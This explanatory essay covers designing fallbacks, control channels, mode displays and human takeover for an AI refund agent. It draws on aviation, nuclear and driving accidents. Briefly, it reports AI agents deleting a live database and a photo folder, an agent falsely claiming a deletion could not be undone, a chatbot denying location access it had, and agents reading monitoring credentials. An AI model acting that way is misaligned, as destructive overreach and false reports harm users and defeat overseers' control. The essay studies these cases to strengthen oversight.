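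When a retailer has blocked an AI agent from making payments, an hour with no payments from the agent in the bank's record is good evidence that the block is working only if the record is still updating, because a frozen feed would look the same. The retailer can check both the block and the record by sending two test payments of one penny to its own account. The payment system should refuse the one sent with the agent's credentials, and the one sent through the staff's route should appear in the bank's record. This also works for an agent that acts so rarely that an hour without payments would be normal.

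Staff should confirm that the channel they are relying on works before they change anything else. When Voyager 1's fault protection switched transmitters in October 2024, engineers first sent a command to confirm that the other transmitter was working, according to NASA. They did not risk turning the main one back on before they knew what had caused the switch.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

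On 4 October 2021, Facebook (now Meta) lost its services and most of the means of repairing them. According to the engineering account it published the next day (Facebook, 2021), a command run during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of the network between its data centres disconnected all of them. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool prevented it from doing so.

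An automatic fallback then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. If one of these servers loses contact with the data centres, it stops advertising its address to the internet. That makes sense when one location has a fault and others can take over. This time every location lost contact at once, so all the DNS servers stopped advertising their addresses. Nobody outside could find Facebook's servers, although the DNS servers still worked.

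During Facebook's October 2021 outage, engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network or the *out-of-band* network, a separate path intended for such emergencies. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed DNS. Employees lost access to email and internal messaging, and their digital badges no longer opened the offices, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

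Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify even from inside. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* reports that the outage began at 15:42 UTC and that Facebook appeared to reconnect at about 21:28, nearly six hours later.

Restoring everything at once could have caused new crashes. Individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return to full load might have damaged electrical systems. Engineers increased the load gradually, as they had practised in drills that took whole regions offline, but they had never simulated losing the entire network between the data centres.

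The account doesn't explain why the out-of-band network failed, and the company refused to tell Communications of the ACM more about the audit tool. But backup paths often fail this way. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory acknowledges "numerous instances" in which supposedly redundant systems failed to switch to the backup. Before the retailer counts a second control channel as separate, someone has to list what each channel needs, such as the sign-in service, DNS, the cloud account and the office door. An agreement that the bank will hold all refunds after a phone call from a named employee needs none of these.

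### Heartbeats and expiring permissions

A system also needs a defined behaviour for when contact fails. A *heartbeat* is a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is still running and connected. If the signal stops, the receiver acts without waiting for an order.

Spacecraft use a slow version called a command-loss timer. Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that the timer counts down, usually from several days, and that every command from Earth resets it. If the timer on the Saturn probe Cassini reached zero, the probe would enter safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command. It would then swap radio parts and change its orientation in stages, pausing five to seven hours between stages, and repeat the cycle until a command got through.

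A similar timer restored control of CAPSTONE, a small lunar satellite. From 26 January 2023, the satellite could send data but not receive commands. SpaceNews reports that the timer rebooted the satellite's computer on 6 February, after which controllers could command it again.

Cassini's response tries to restore contact, but the refund agent should first lose its powers. An expiring permit removes them without any command. The payment system accepts the agent's instructions only while the permit is valid, and the retailer's control service keeps renewing it. If each permit lasts T seconds, the agent's authority lapses at most T seconds after contact is lost. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

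The payment system has to do the timing, since an agent could ignore its own clock. It also has to check the permit when it pays each refund, or the 60 refunds waiting for returned parcels will go out anyway.

A short T limits the harm but makes the agent stop needlessly during brief network faults. Suppose the control service renews the permit every second, so the agent stops only if an interruption lasts about as long as the permit. Checking and restarting the agent after each stop takes £5 worth of a clerk's time. The database fault costs £480 an hour, and contact fails during such a fault once a year. The numbers of interruptions below are invented.

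| Permit lasts | Needless stops per month | Cost of those stops | Most a fault can cost after contact fails | Average monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 300 | £1,500 | £1.33 | £1,500 |
| 1 minute | 40 | £200 | £8 | £201 |
| 10 minutes | 4 | £20 | £80 | £27 |
| 1 hour | 0.2 | £1 | £480 | £41 |

The last column is the cost of the stops plus a twelfth of the yearly loss. Ten minutes is the cheapest of the four. If the same fault cost £48,000 an hour, one minute would be cheaper than ten.

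No workable value of T protects against a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. The standing permit would then cover ordinary refunds, and a deletion would require a separate permit.

Automatic renewal shows that the control service is running, but not that anybody is watching. The retailer could make the clerk renew the permit herself, but at ten-minute intervals she would press the button 48 times in an eight-hour shift and would soon do it by habit. A breakdown of the control service would also stop every copy of the agent at once, much as Facebook's DNS servers all withdrew together. That is tolerable for refunds. When the permit lapses, the agent can still record complaints. When contact returns, it can send a list of what it did while disconnected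 and stay restricted until a clerk has read the list.

### Isolation, access and attackers

If cutting off the agent's network would also lock staff out, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's priorities suggest accepting a short loss of monitoring when harm is spreading fast, but not a long loss of control. The retailer can often avoid this choice by preparing an isolation rule that blocks every connection except the control channel and a one-way path to the logging machine.

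Data could also leak through that path. An agent that can write free text into a log could put customers' data there, and if another company hosts the log, the data will leave the retailer's network. Having the software around the agent write the entries in a fixed format is safer. Staff without such a path may still be able to copy the machine's memory through the hosting software, which doesn't need the machine's own network connection.

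An attacker who seized the control channel could stop every refund or lift a restriction that staff had just imposed. Emergency modes can make such an attack easier. The Aerospace Corporation's *Subvert Protections via Safe-Mode* (2022) warns that spacecraft in safe mode often relax their checks on incoming commands and send less data to Earth, which gives an attacker a reason to trigger safe mode. The document requires authentication, logging and protection against replay to stay on in safe mode. In a replay, an attacker records a genuine command, such as last week's order to restore payments, and sends it again. A digital signature proves who issued the order, and a counter or time stamp shows that it is new.

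The retailer should also keep its emergency keys on a machine the agent can't reach, because OpenAI's agents were able to read the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors.

Strict security also slows down the people responding to an incident. Facebook acknowledged in its engineering account that its protections against intruders delayed the repair, but argued that they were worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That tradeoff is reasonable for a social network, but less so for a hospital that needs to stop an AI agent from ordering the wrong drugs.

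The retailer can ease the conflict by limiting the emergency channel to holding payments, saving the agent's state and reporting what is running. A thief with the key could then disrupt refunds but not pay himself. This makes it safer to have a key that is quick to use. The retailer could keep a key in a sealed envelope in the finance office, make it work without the company's sign-in system, and have every use alert several colleagues.

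## Showing operators what mode the system is in

A working control channel is little use to an operator who is wrong about what the system is doing. Suppose a second clerk starts work at noon, half an hour after the refund agent went into propose-only mode. She clicks "Approve" on a refund, not realizing that the click no longer releases the money and only files a draft for someone to pay by hand. She tells the customer that the refund is on its way, but nobody pays it.

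The clerk's false belief about the mode is mode confusion, and her click is a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats such errors as joint breakdowns of the person and the machine. They require both a user who has lost track of the system's configuration and a system that responds to the same input differently in different modes. The retailer can address the first by making sure the clerk knows about the switch, or the second by relabeling the button "Send to finance" while the agent can't pay.

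### Modes that change by themselves

Much of the research on mode errors comes from airliners with computerised displays. Sarter and Woods (1993) reported to NASA on an experiment testing how well pilots understood and kept track of their flight management system. Their paper *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* argues that flexibility makes automation harder to supervise, because the supervisor has to know more about how it works, choose the right mode, and keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing. It warns that designers who add modes without helping people do this create new kinds of error.

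On a simple machine, the mode changes only when the operator moves a switch, so the operator can remember changing it. An automated system may change mode by itself when it reaches a target, hits a limit or loses a sensor. If the only sign of the change is a few small letters on a display, the operator has little reason to look at them.

The danger grows when a control's effect depends on the mode. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Its pilots used the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Dialling "33" could mean 3.3 degrees, a normal approach, or 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as steep. The investigators could not prove that the crew had confused the two modes, but considered it one of the most likely explanations.

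### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account of what happened in the cockpit is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air-accident investigation agency.

On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a *control law*. Under normal law, the computers prevent a *stall* even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Under alternate law, the stall protection disappears and only a warning remains. In the version of alternate law that applied to Flight 447, sideways stick movements controlled the surfaces directly, while pushing or pulling the stick worked much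 as it did under normal law.

At 2:10:05 UTC, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate law. The aircraft rolled more than eight degrees in two seconds. The pilot flying took over, overcorrected the roll and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft soon climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. The captain returned during the stall but could not work out what was wrong. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

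The original fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one wrong for at most 61. By then the crew had lost control of the aircraft, although its engines and control surfaces were responding normally.

| What had changed | What the cockpit showed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The computers had rejected the speed measurements | Wrong speeds, and a small flag beside the speed scale | A message that the measurements disagreed |
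| The autopilot and automatic thrust had disconnected | An alarm and text messages | The reason |
| Alternate law had replaced normal law | "PROT LOST" | Which protections remained |
| The steering guidance had changed its target | Green guidance bars, with the new mode in separate text | A prompt to check the new mode |
| The stall warning had lost valid data | Silence | A sign that the stall was continuing |

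The computers had detected the inconsistent speeds, but the messages listed only the consequences. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The screen had seven lines for messages, and the messages kept changing order. The message "PROT LOST" was also imprecise, since the aircraft still limited the load on its structure.

The flight director is a set of guidance bars that show a pilot where to steer. Several times, the bars disappeared when the speed data became invalid and returned automatically when it recovered. Before the fault, they had shown the pilots how to hold their cruising altitude, but they returned with targets for a climb, first of 6,000 feet a minute and later of 1,400. They reappeared four seconds before the sustained stall warning began, so they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose when he needed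 to lower it.

The stall warning then became misleading in a different way. It relied on sensors for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To prevent false warnings, the computers treated the sensors' readings as invalid whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. During the stall the measured speeds fell that low, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

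The crew did have useful information. Within about ten seconds, both pilots had said they had lost their speed indications, and the pilot not flying read out the change to alternate law. He later noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend. An emergency procedure existed for unreliable speeds, but neither pilot called for it. They had practised it in a simulator, shortly after take-off, without any of the messages they now faced. No display showed the angle of attack, and the markings for minimum speed had disappeared. Other crews might have reacted similarly. In the earlier cases of lost speed readings that BEA examined, almost all the pilots who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant.

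The recorders captured what the pilots said, how they moved the controls and when the warnings sounded, but not what the pilots believed. The cockpit had no camera, so BEA had to reconstruct the displays, and for part of the first minute it could determine the speed shown on the right-hand side only within limits. It judged that the pilot flying was very concerned about going too fast and had probably followed the guidance bars. It said only that he may have thought the aircraft was already flying too fast, and that he may have trusted it not to stall.

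BEA lists the crew's inputs among the causes of the crash, alongside poor training and unclear displays, but it does not apportion blame. A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but an appeal court convicted both of manslaughter in May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

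The BEA asked Europe's aviation regulator to consider a dedicated warning when the computers detect such a fault, to review whether the guidance bars should reappear without crew action, and to review how the stall warning behaves at very low speeds. The last two recommendations also apply to software agents. If a fallback has removed the refund agent's power to pay, that power should not return just because a sensor reading has recovered. If the check on account names loses its connection to the bank, the clerk's screen should show "No data since 11:42" instead of clearing the alert.

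### Alarm floods

Sound was also a problem on Flight 447. In the 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning, an alert that the aircraft had left its selected altitude sounded for 34 seconds. One of the pilots pressed a button lit amber, possibly to stop the noise, but the button that would have silenced the alert was the unlit one next to it. BEA could not rule out that the crew failed to recognise the stall warning amid the noise.

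On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the cooling system at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting the reactor's cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that held it open. They also mistakenly concluded from a high water level in one part of the system that it held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

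The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. One operator told the commission he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information.

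Industry guides have since given figures for how many alarms one operator can handle. The best-known are EEMUA 191, from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard for process plants such as refineries.

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average in normal operation | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes is very likely acceptable; more than 1 a minute is very likely not | About 1 in 10 minutes is very likely acceptable; about 2 is the most an operator can manage |
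| Ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 should be manageable; 20 to 100 is hard to cope with; more than 100 is excessive | More than 10 is an alarm flood |
| Share of time in flood | – | Less than 1% |

A fallback can easily exceed these limits. After the switch at 11:30, the refund agent's three copies may keep trying to pay 120 refunds an hour. If every refusal by the payment system raises an alert, the clerk gets 20 in ten minutes, twice the ISA-18.2 threshold for an alarm flood. The eleventh alert, which exceeds that threshold, reaches her within about five minutes. An alert that a sub-agent is still paying refunds could arrive among these, which all carry the same information.

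ISA-18.2 reserves "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response. Under that definition, a refused payment isn't an alarm, because the fallback is supposed to refuse it. The payment system can log the refusals and show a running total. A payment that gets through despite the restriction should raise an alarm at once, and so should a loss of contact with the payment system.

Alarm counts are a rough guide. Ten repeats of a familiar alarm may be easier to handle than two that point to different causes, and the altitude alert on Flight 447, which did harm because it kept sounding, would barely add to a count. Grouping alarms is also risky, because the retailer may hide a second fault if it suppresses every alarm from the agent after a switch. It should suppress only the alarms it expects and show the clerk that it has done so.

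### What a switch message should contain

The pilots of Flight 447 could see what had disconnected but not why, and they had to work out which protections remained. At Three Mile Island, the panel showed the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's actual position. A message about a mode change should therefore include the change the system has confirmed, the reason for it, what the system still does and what it has stopped doing.

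With software agents, operators also need to know what is pending. Wang and colleagues found 38 incidents in which people could not tell what an AI system was doing, had done or would do next. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. A message about pending work has to include what will happen if the operator does nothing, what she must do and the deadline for doing it.

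In the refund case, the clerk's order blocked new payments but not the 60 already waiting for returned parcels. Suppose the warehouse starts scanning parcels at 13:00.

| Operator's question | Poor message | Better message |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Safe mode activated. | 11:30. The refund agent can no longer pay refunds. The payment system has confirmed this. |
| Why? | Anomaly detected. | A clerk ordered the switch after two refunds went to the wrong accounts. Cause unknown. |
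| What still works? | Some features may be limited. | It answers customers and drafts refunds. Drafts may contain wrong account numbers. |
| What has stopped? | – | All new payments by the agent, on web chat, email and phone. |
| What is pending? | – | 60 refunds requested earlier will still go out when the warehouse scans the parcels. |
| What must I do, and by when? | Please monitor the situation. | Put those 60 on hold before scanning starts at 13:00. If you do nothing, they will be paid. Check each draft's account number with the bank before paying. |

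Every statement in the poor message is true, but a clerk who reads it could reasonably conclude that no action is needed. The better message states that the cause is unknown, because at 11:30 nobody has connected the wrong payments with the database change, and a confident guess could misdirect the investigation. If the switch had also replaced the agent's model with a weaker one, the first line would need to name the new model.

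The payment system should supply the facts in the message, since the agent may have no record of losing its powers. The clerk's screen should also show the current mode for as long as it lasts, rather than announce it once, along with the time it began, the person who ordered it and the deadline for the 60 refunds. Otherwise, the clerk who arrives at noon would have to work out what had happened in her absence, as the captain did when he returned to the cockpit in the middle of the stall.

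### Explanations when time is short

The better message is about 100 words long and takes most people around 25 seconds to read. Even if the refund agent were still losing the retailer £480 an hour, that delay would cost only £3.33. On Flight 447, 25 seconds was more than half the time between the autopilot's disconnection and the sustained stall warning. BEA found that reading the messages took time and attention away from flying the aircraft.

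An explanation saves time only if it shortens the decision by more than the time it takes to read. It may still be worth a delay if it prevents a serious mistake. When seconds matter, the message should start with the action, such as "Hold the 60 waiting refunds", and give the reason afterwards. The operator then acts before she fully understands, so the action should do little harm if the message is wrong.

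Experiments support part of this reasoning. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked 731 people to find their way out of mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations could make people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but the effect depended on how hard the maze was and how much effort the explanation took to use. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A clerk with thirty seconds per refund will probably ignore a paragraph of reasoning, but she might use two account names shown side by side with the mismatch highlighted.

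Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues added time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), using logic puzzles. The pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful, and people who tended to rely too much on the AI used the assistance differently from other people. A display that works well in an unhurried trial may therefore work badly in an emergency. Puzzles and mazes also differ greatly from a failing system with real money at stake, and trained clerks may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment. The retailer would learn more by timing its own clerks on realistic incidents, with and without the explanation.

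### When the AI under suspicion writes the summary

A language model can turn thousands of log entries into a page in seconds, which would save time for the clerk with 300 refunds to examine. But the refund agent's own summary of the morning might read, "I issued 300 refunds worth £12,000. Every account number matched our records." Both sentences would be accurate, but the clerk wouldn't learn from them that the records were wrong.

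An agent can also be wrong about itself. Wang and colleagues describe how Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database and then told the founder, Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the deletion back. He tried anyway and recovered the data.

An AI agent's confession is also an unreliable explanation of what it did. After deleting PocketOS's database, the coding agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". A language model can produce such an apology whether or not it describes what caused the action. The company also can't learn from it which access token allowed the deletion, which it needs to know to prevent another.

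If a separate model summarizes the logs, operators don't have to rely on the model under suspicion, but the summary can still contain ordinary mistakes. Apple's AI once summarized BBC alerts about a darts semi-final as a notification that a player had won the championship, before the final took place. References to sources don't prevent such mistakes by themselves. A report that Deloitte prepared for the Australian government with help from an AI model included invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. Logs can also contain text from customers or attackers, some of which may be written to mislead a model that reads it.

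The retailer can still use AI for the summary if it limits what people have to take on trust. Ordinary software should do the counting and compare all 300 payments with the bank's record of who owns each account. A separate model can then describe the results and link each claim to a log entry that the agent could not have altered. Software can check that each entry exists, but a person has to check that it supports the claim. A label on the summary should show that an AI wrote it and which parts a person has checked. In 224 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it.

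Spot checks are a weak substitute for the full comparison. Suppose the summary lists 30 wrong refunds and describes the other 270 as correct, and a clerk checks 30 of those 270 at random. She has about a 3.5% chance of missing every error if 27 of the 270 are wrong, but about a 70% chance if only three are. A small sample can expose a summary that is badly wrong, but it can't show that the retailer has found every customer whose money went to somebody else.

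## How people take over: time, understanding and practice

The refund clerk can learn from a clear message what the agent has stopped doing, but someone then has to do that work. If she has to pay customers by hand from 11:30, she needs a login for the payment system, but she also has to know which of the morning's account numbers to distrust and remember how to check a claim against the refund policy without the agent's draft.

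A takeover has four stages, which often overlap.

| Stage | Driver of an automated car | Refund clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the car's request | Sees that two complaints match |
| Regaining control | Takes the wheel and steers or brakes | Gets confirmation that the agent can no longer pay |
| Understanding | Works out where the other cars are and why the system gave up | Connects the wrong payments with the database change |
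| Performing well | Avoids the hazard without creating another | Pays the right customers at a rate she can keep up |

Most of the evidence comes from cars, and researchers have mostly timed how long drivers take to regain control, because sensors can record it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which usually means turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. A driver can do either before she understands why she needs to take over. The *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless-car project, describes a 2009 experiment in which drivers responded to the signal at once but braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along, because they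 were less aware of the situation.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The 520 takeover times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each time is a group's average or median, so individual drivers varied more.

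In comparisons within the same experiment, drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Age had no consistent effect on how quickly they took over.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore have checked her mirrors and adjusted her seat first, and a fast takeover may be a panicked swerve. Zhang and colleagues measured only how quickly drivers took over, and warn against treating a short takeover time as a sign of safety.

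*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a study of non-emergency takeovers, such as a driver might make before leaving a motorway. A simulated car travelling at 70 mph asked 26 drivers to resume control, which they were to do only when they felt safe. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the full results.

| Before the request, the driver was | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
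|---|---|---|---|
| Not occupied with another task | 1.98 s | 4.57 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading a magazine | 3.18 s | 6.06 s | 20.99 s |

Reading slowed the typical driver's response by about a second and a half, but the slowest response came from someone who wasn't reading. The car asked drivers to take over every 30 to 45 seconds, so they had far more practice than someone who has been reading for an hour, and much less time to lose track of the road.

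Steady driving takes longer still. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed 37 drivers in a simulator whose automation switched itself off every six minutes or whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control and 35 to 40 to stabilise their steering. When the automation switched off at regular intervals, they kept their eyes on the road more consistently and corrected their steering more. Eriksson's thesis notes that the car gave no advance request to take over, which may have lengthened the delay. The 40-second figure is therefore not universal, but it is a reason not to count a takeover as complete as soon as the driver touches the wheel.

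### Why the mean is the wrong figure to design for

Takeover times have a long tail. Most drivers respond within a few seconds of each other, but a few take several times as long, and those few are the most likely to crash. For example, suppose takeover times for a car have a median of 6 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for reaction times, with a spread (σ) of 0.5.

| Time the car allows | Chosen to match | Late drivers per 100,000 takeovers |
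|---|---|---|
| 6.8 s | The mean | 40,000 |
| 13.7 s | The 95th percentile | 5,000 |
| 19.2 s | The 99th percentile | 1,000 |
| 50.6 s | The 99.999th percentile | 1 |

If a car allows drivers only the average time to take over, two in five will be too late. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urges designers to accommodate the full range of response times. Ergonomists usually design for the 90% of people between the 5th and 95th percentiles, according to Eriksson's thesis. That works for a car seat, because someone too tall for it is only uncomfortable.

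The percentile of takeover times that a car should allow for depends on what happens to drivers who take longer. If the car can pull over by itself when the driver doesn't respond, the 95th is defensible, because the other 5% end up stopped at the roadside. If a late driver crashes, even the 99th is too low. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from times beyond the 99.999th percentile, for example because the driver is asleep, and they decline to recommend a safe time from their data. Twenty-six drivers are too few to estimate that percentile. To be 95% confident that no more than one takeover in 100,000 is late, a manufacturer would have to observe about 300,000 takeovers without a late one.

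Giving drivers more time helps only up to a point. At 70 mph a car covers almost a mile in 50.6 seconds, much farther than its sensors can detect. Liang and colleagues also found that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The studies they reviewed recommend 5 to 15 seconds, and many experimenters use 7, although some of this research suggests that drivers are still poorly aware of the road after 7 seconds.

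They propose that the car predict how long this driver will need on this road and add a buffer. In the experiments they examined, the takeover typically took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time was on average 6 seconds longer. Over two-thirds of the time a driver needs therefore comes after she first steers or brakes. The refund clerk is in a similar position at 11:30, when she has stopped the payments but not yet found out what went wrong.

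### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | The driving system | The operator |
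|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Was looking down |
| 1.2 s | Calculated that a collision was imminent and held back from braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown | – |
| 0.02 s | Disengaged | Took the steering wheel |

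Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added a one-second pause before braking to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator during the pause. After the pause, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely.

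According to the NTSB's 2018 preliminary report, Uber's design relied on the operator to intervene, but "The system is not designed to alert the operator." Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash for the investigators with that braking switched on. It prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

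The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. It said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for weak safeguards against complacency. Some months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two employees to one, and it rarely checked what operators were doing even though it had cameras in the cars. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

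The operator broke Uber's rules, but the design also had no protection against a lapse that any experienced manager could have predicted. An earlier alert wouldn't have been a simple remedy. A person still had time to stop the car 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software had no basis yet for treating Herzberg as a hazard, and a car that sounded an alert for every object it couldn't classify would have sounded them constantly. By the time the software had that basis, only automatic braking could have helped. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second employee back in the car.

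### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the operator's predicament in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Her argument is roughly as follows.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails.
2. People watch badly when little happens. Even a motivated person can't keep paying close attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.
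3. Skills fade without use. This is true of a steady hand and also of knowledge, because people recall most quickly what they use most often.
4. Good decisions require an up-to-date picture of the plant, which operators build up by controlling it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what was happening.
5. People have to take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than in routine work.

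Automation deprives operators of the practice and knowledge they need when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. She also warned that later operators of an automated plant would not have learned to run it by hand, as the first operators had.

Automation can still make a plant safer overall, even if its operators get worse at handling emergencies. Suppose a plant has 100 dangerous situations a year and practised operators mishandle five of them. If an automated system handles 99 and leaves one to operators who are so out of practice that they fail half the time, the plant averages one accident every two years instead of five a year.

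Experiments broadly support this argument. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) pooled 18 of them. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved, but people tended to know less about the situation and to cope worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Propose-only mode can carry the same risk. An agent that shows the clerk two account names leaves the choice to her, but one that recommends "approve" has already made a choice that she can simply accept.

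However, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find this pattern among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Experience may protect people, so the pooled results may apply more to people new to a task than to those who have done it for years.

### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well 16 airline pilots had kept their manual flying skills, using a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. How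 well they kept these mental skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was on.

If the same applies to refunds, the clerk will remember how to enter a payment long after she can no longer spot a suspicious claim. A test that only checks whether she can still use the payment screen would not detect the loss of that skill.

A medical study suggests that such a loss can happen quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study compared only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.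 If the difference is real, their detection rate without the AI fell by about a fifth.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that using the AI caused the drop. The two periods had different patients. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when they performed 1,382 examinations in total, with and without the AI, and tiredness could have lowered the rate. The doctors' choice of which patients to examine without the AI is a less likely explanation, because the date of the examination determined whether they used it. A stronger study would follow similar doctors who never had the AI over the same months.

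A recent study of programmers gives some support to Bainbridge's worry about successors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill someone needs when taking over from a coding agent. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance. People who asked the assistant for explanations scored higher than those who had it write the code. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it doesn't show what happens over a career.

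### People who supervise software agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent work without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the agent's work between one instruction and the next.

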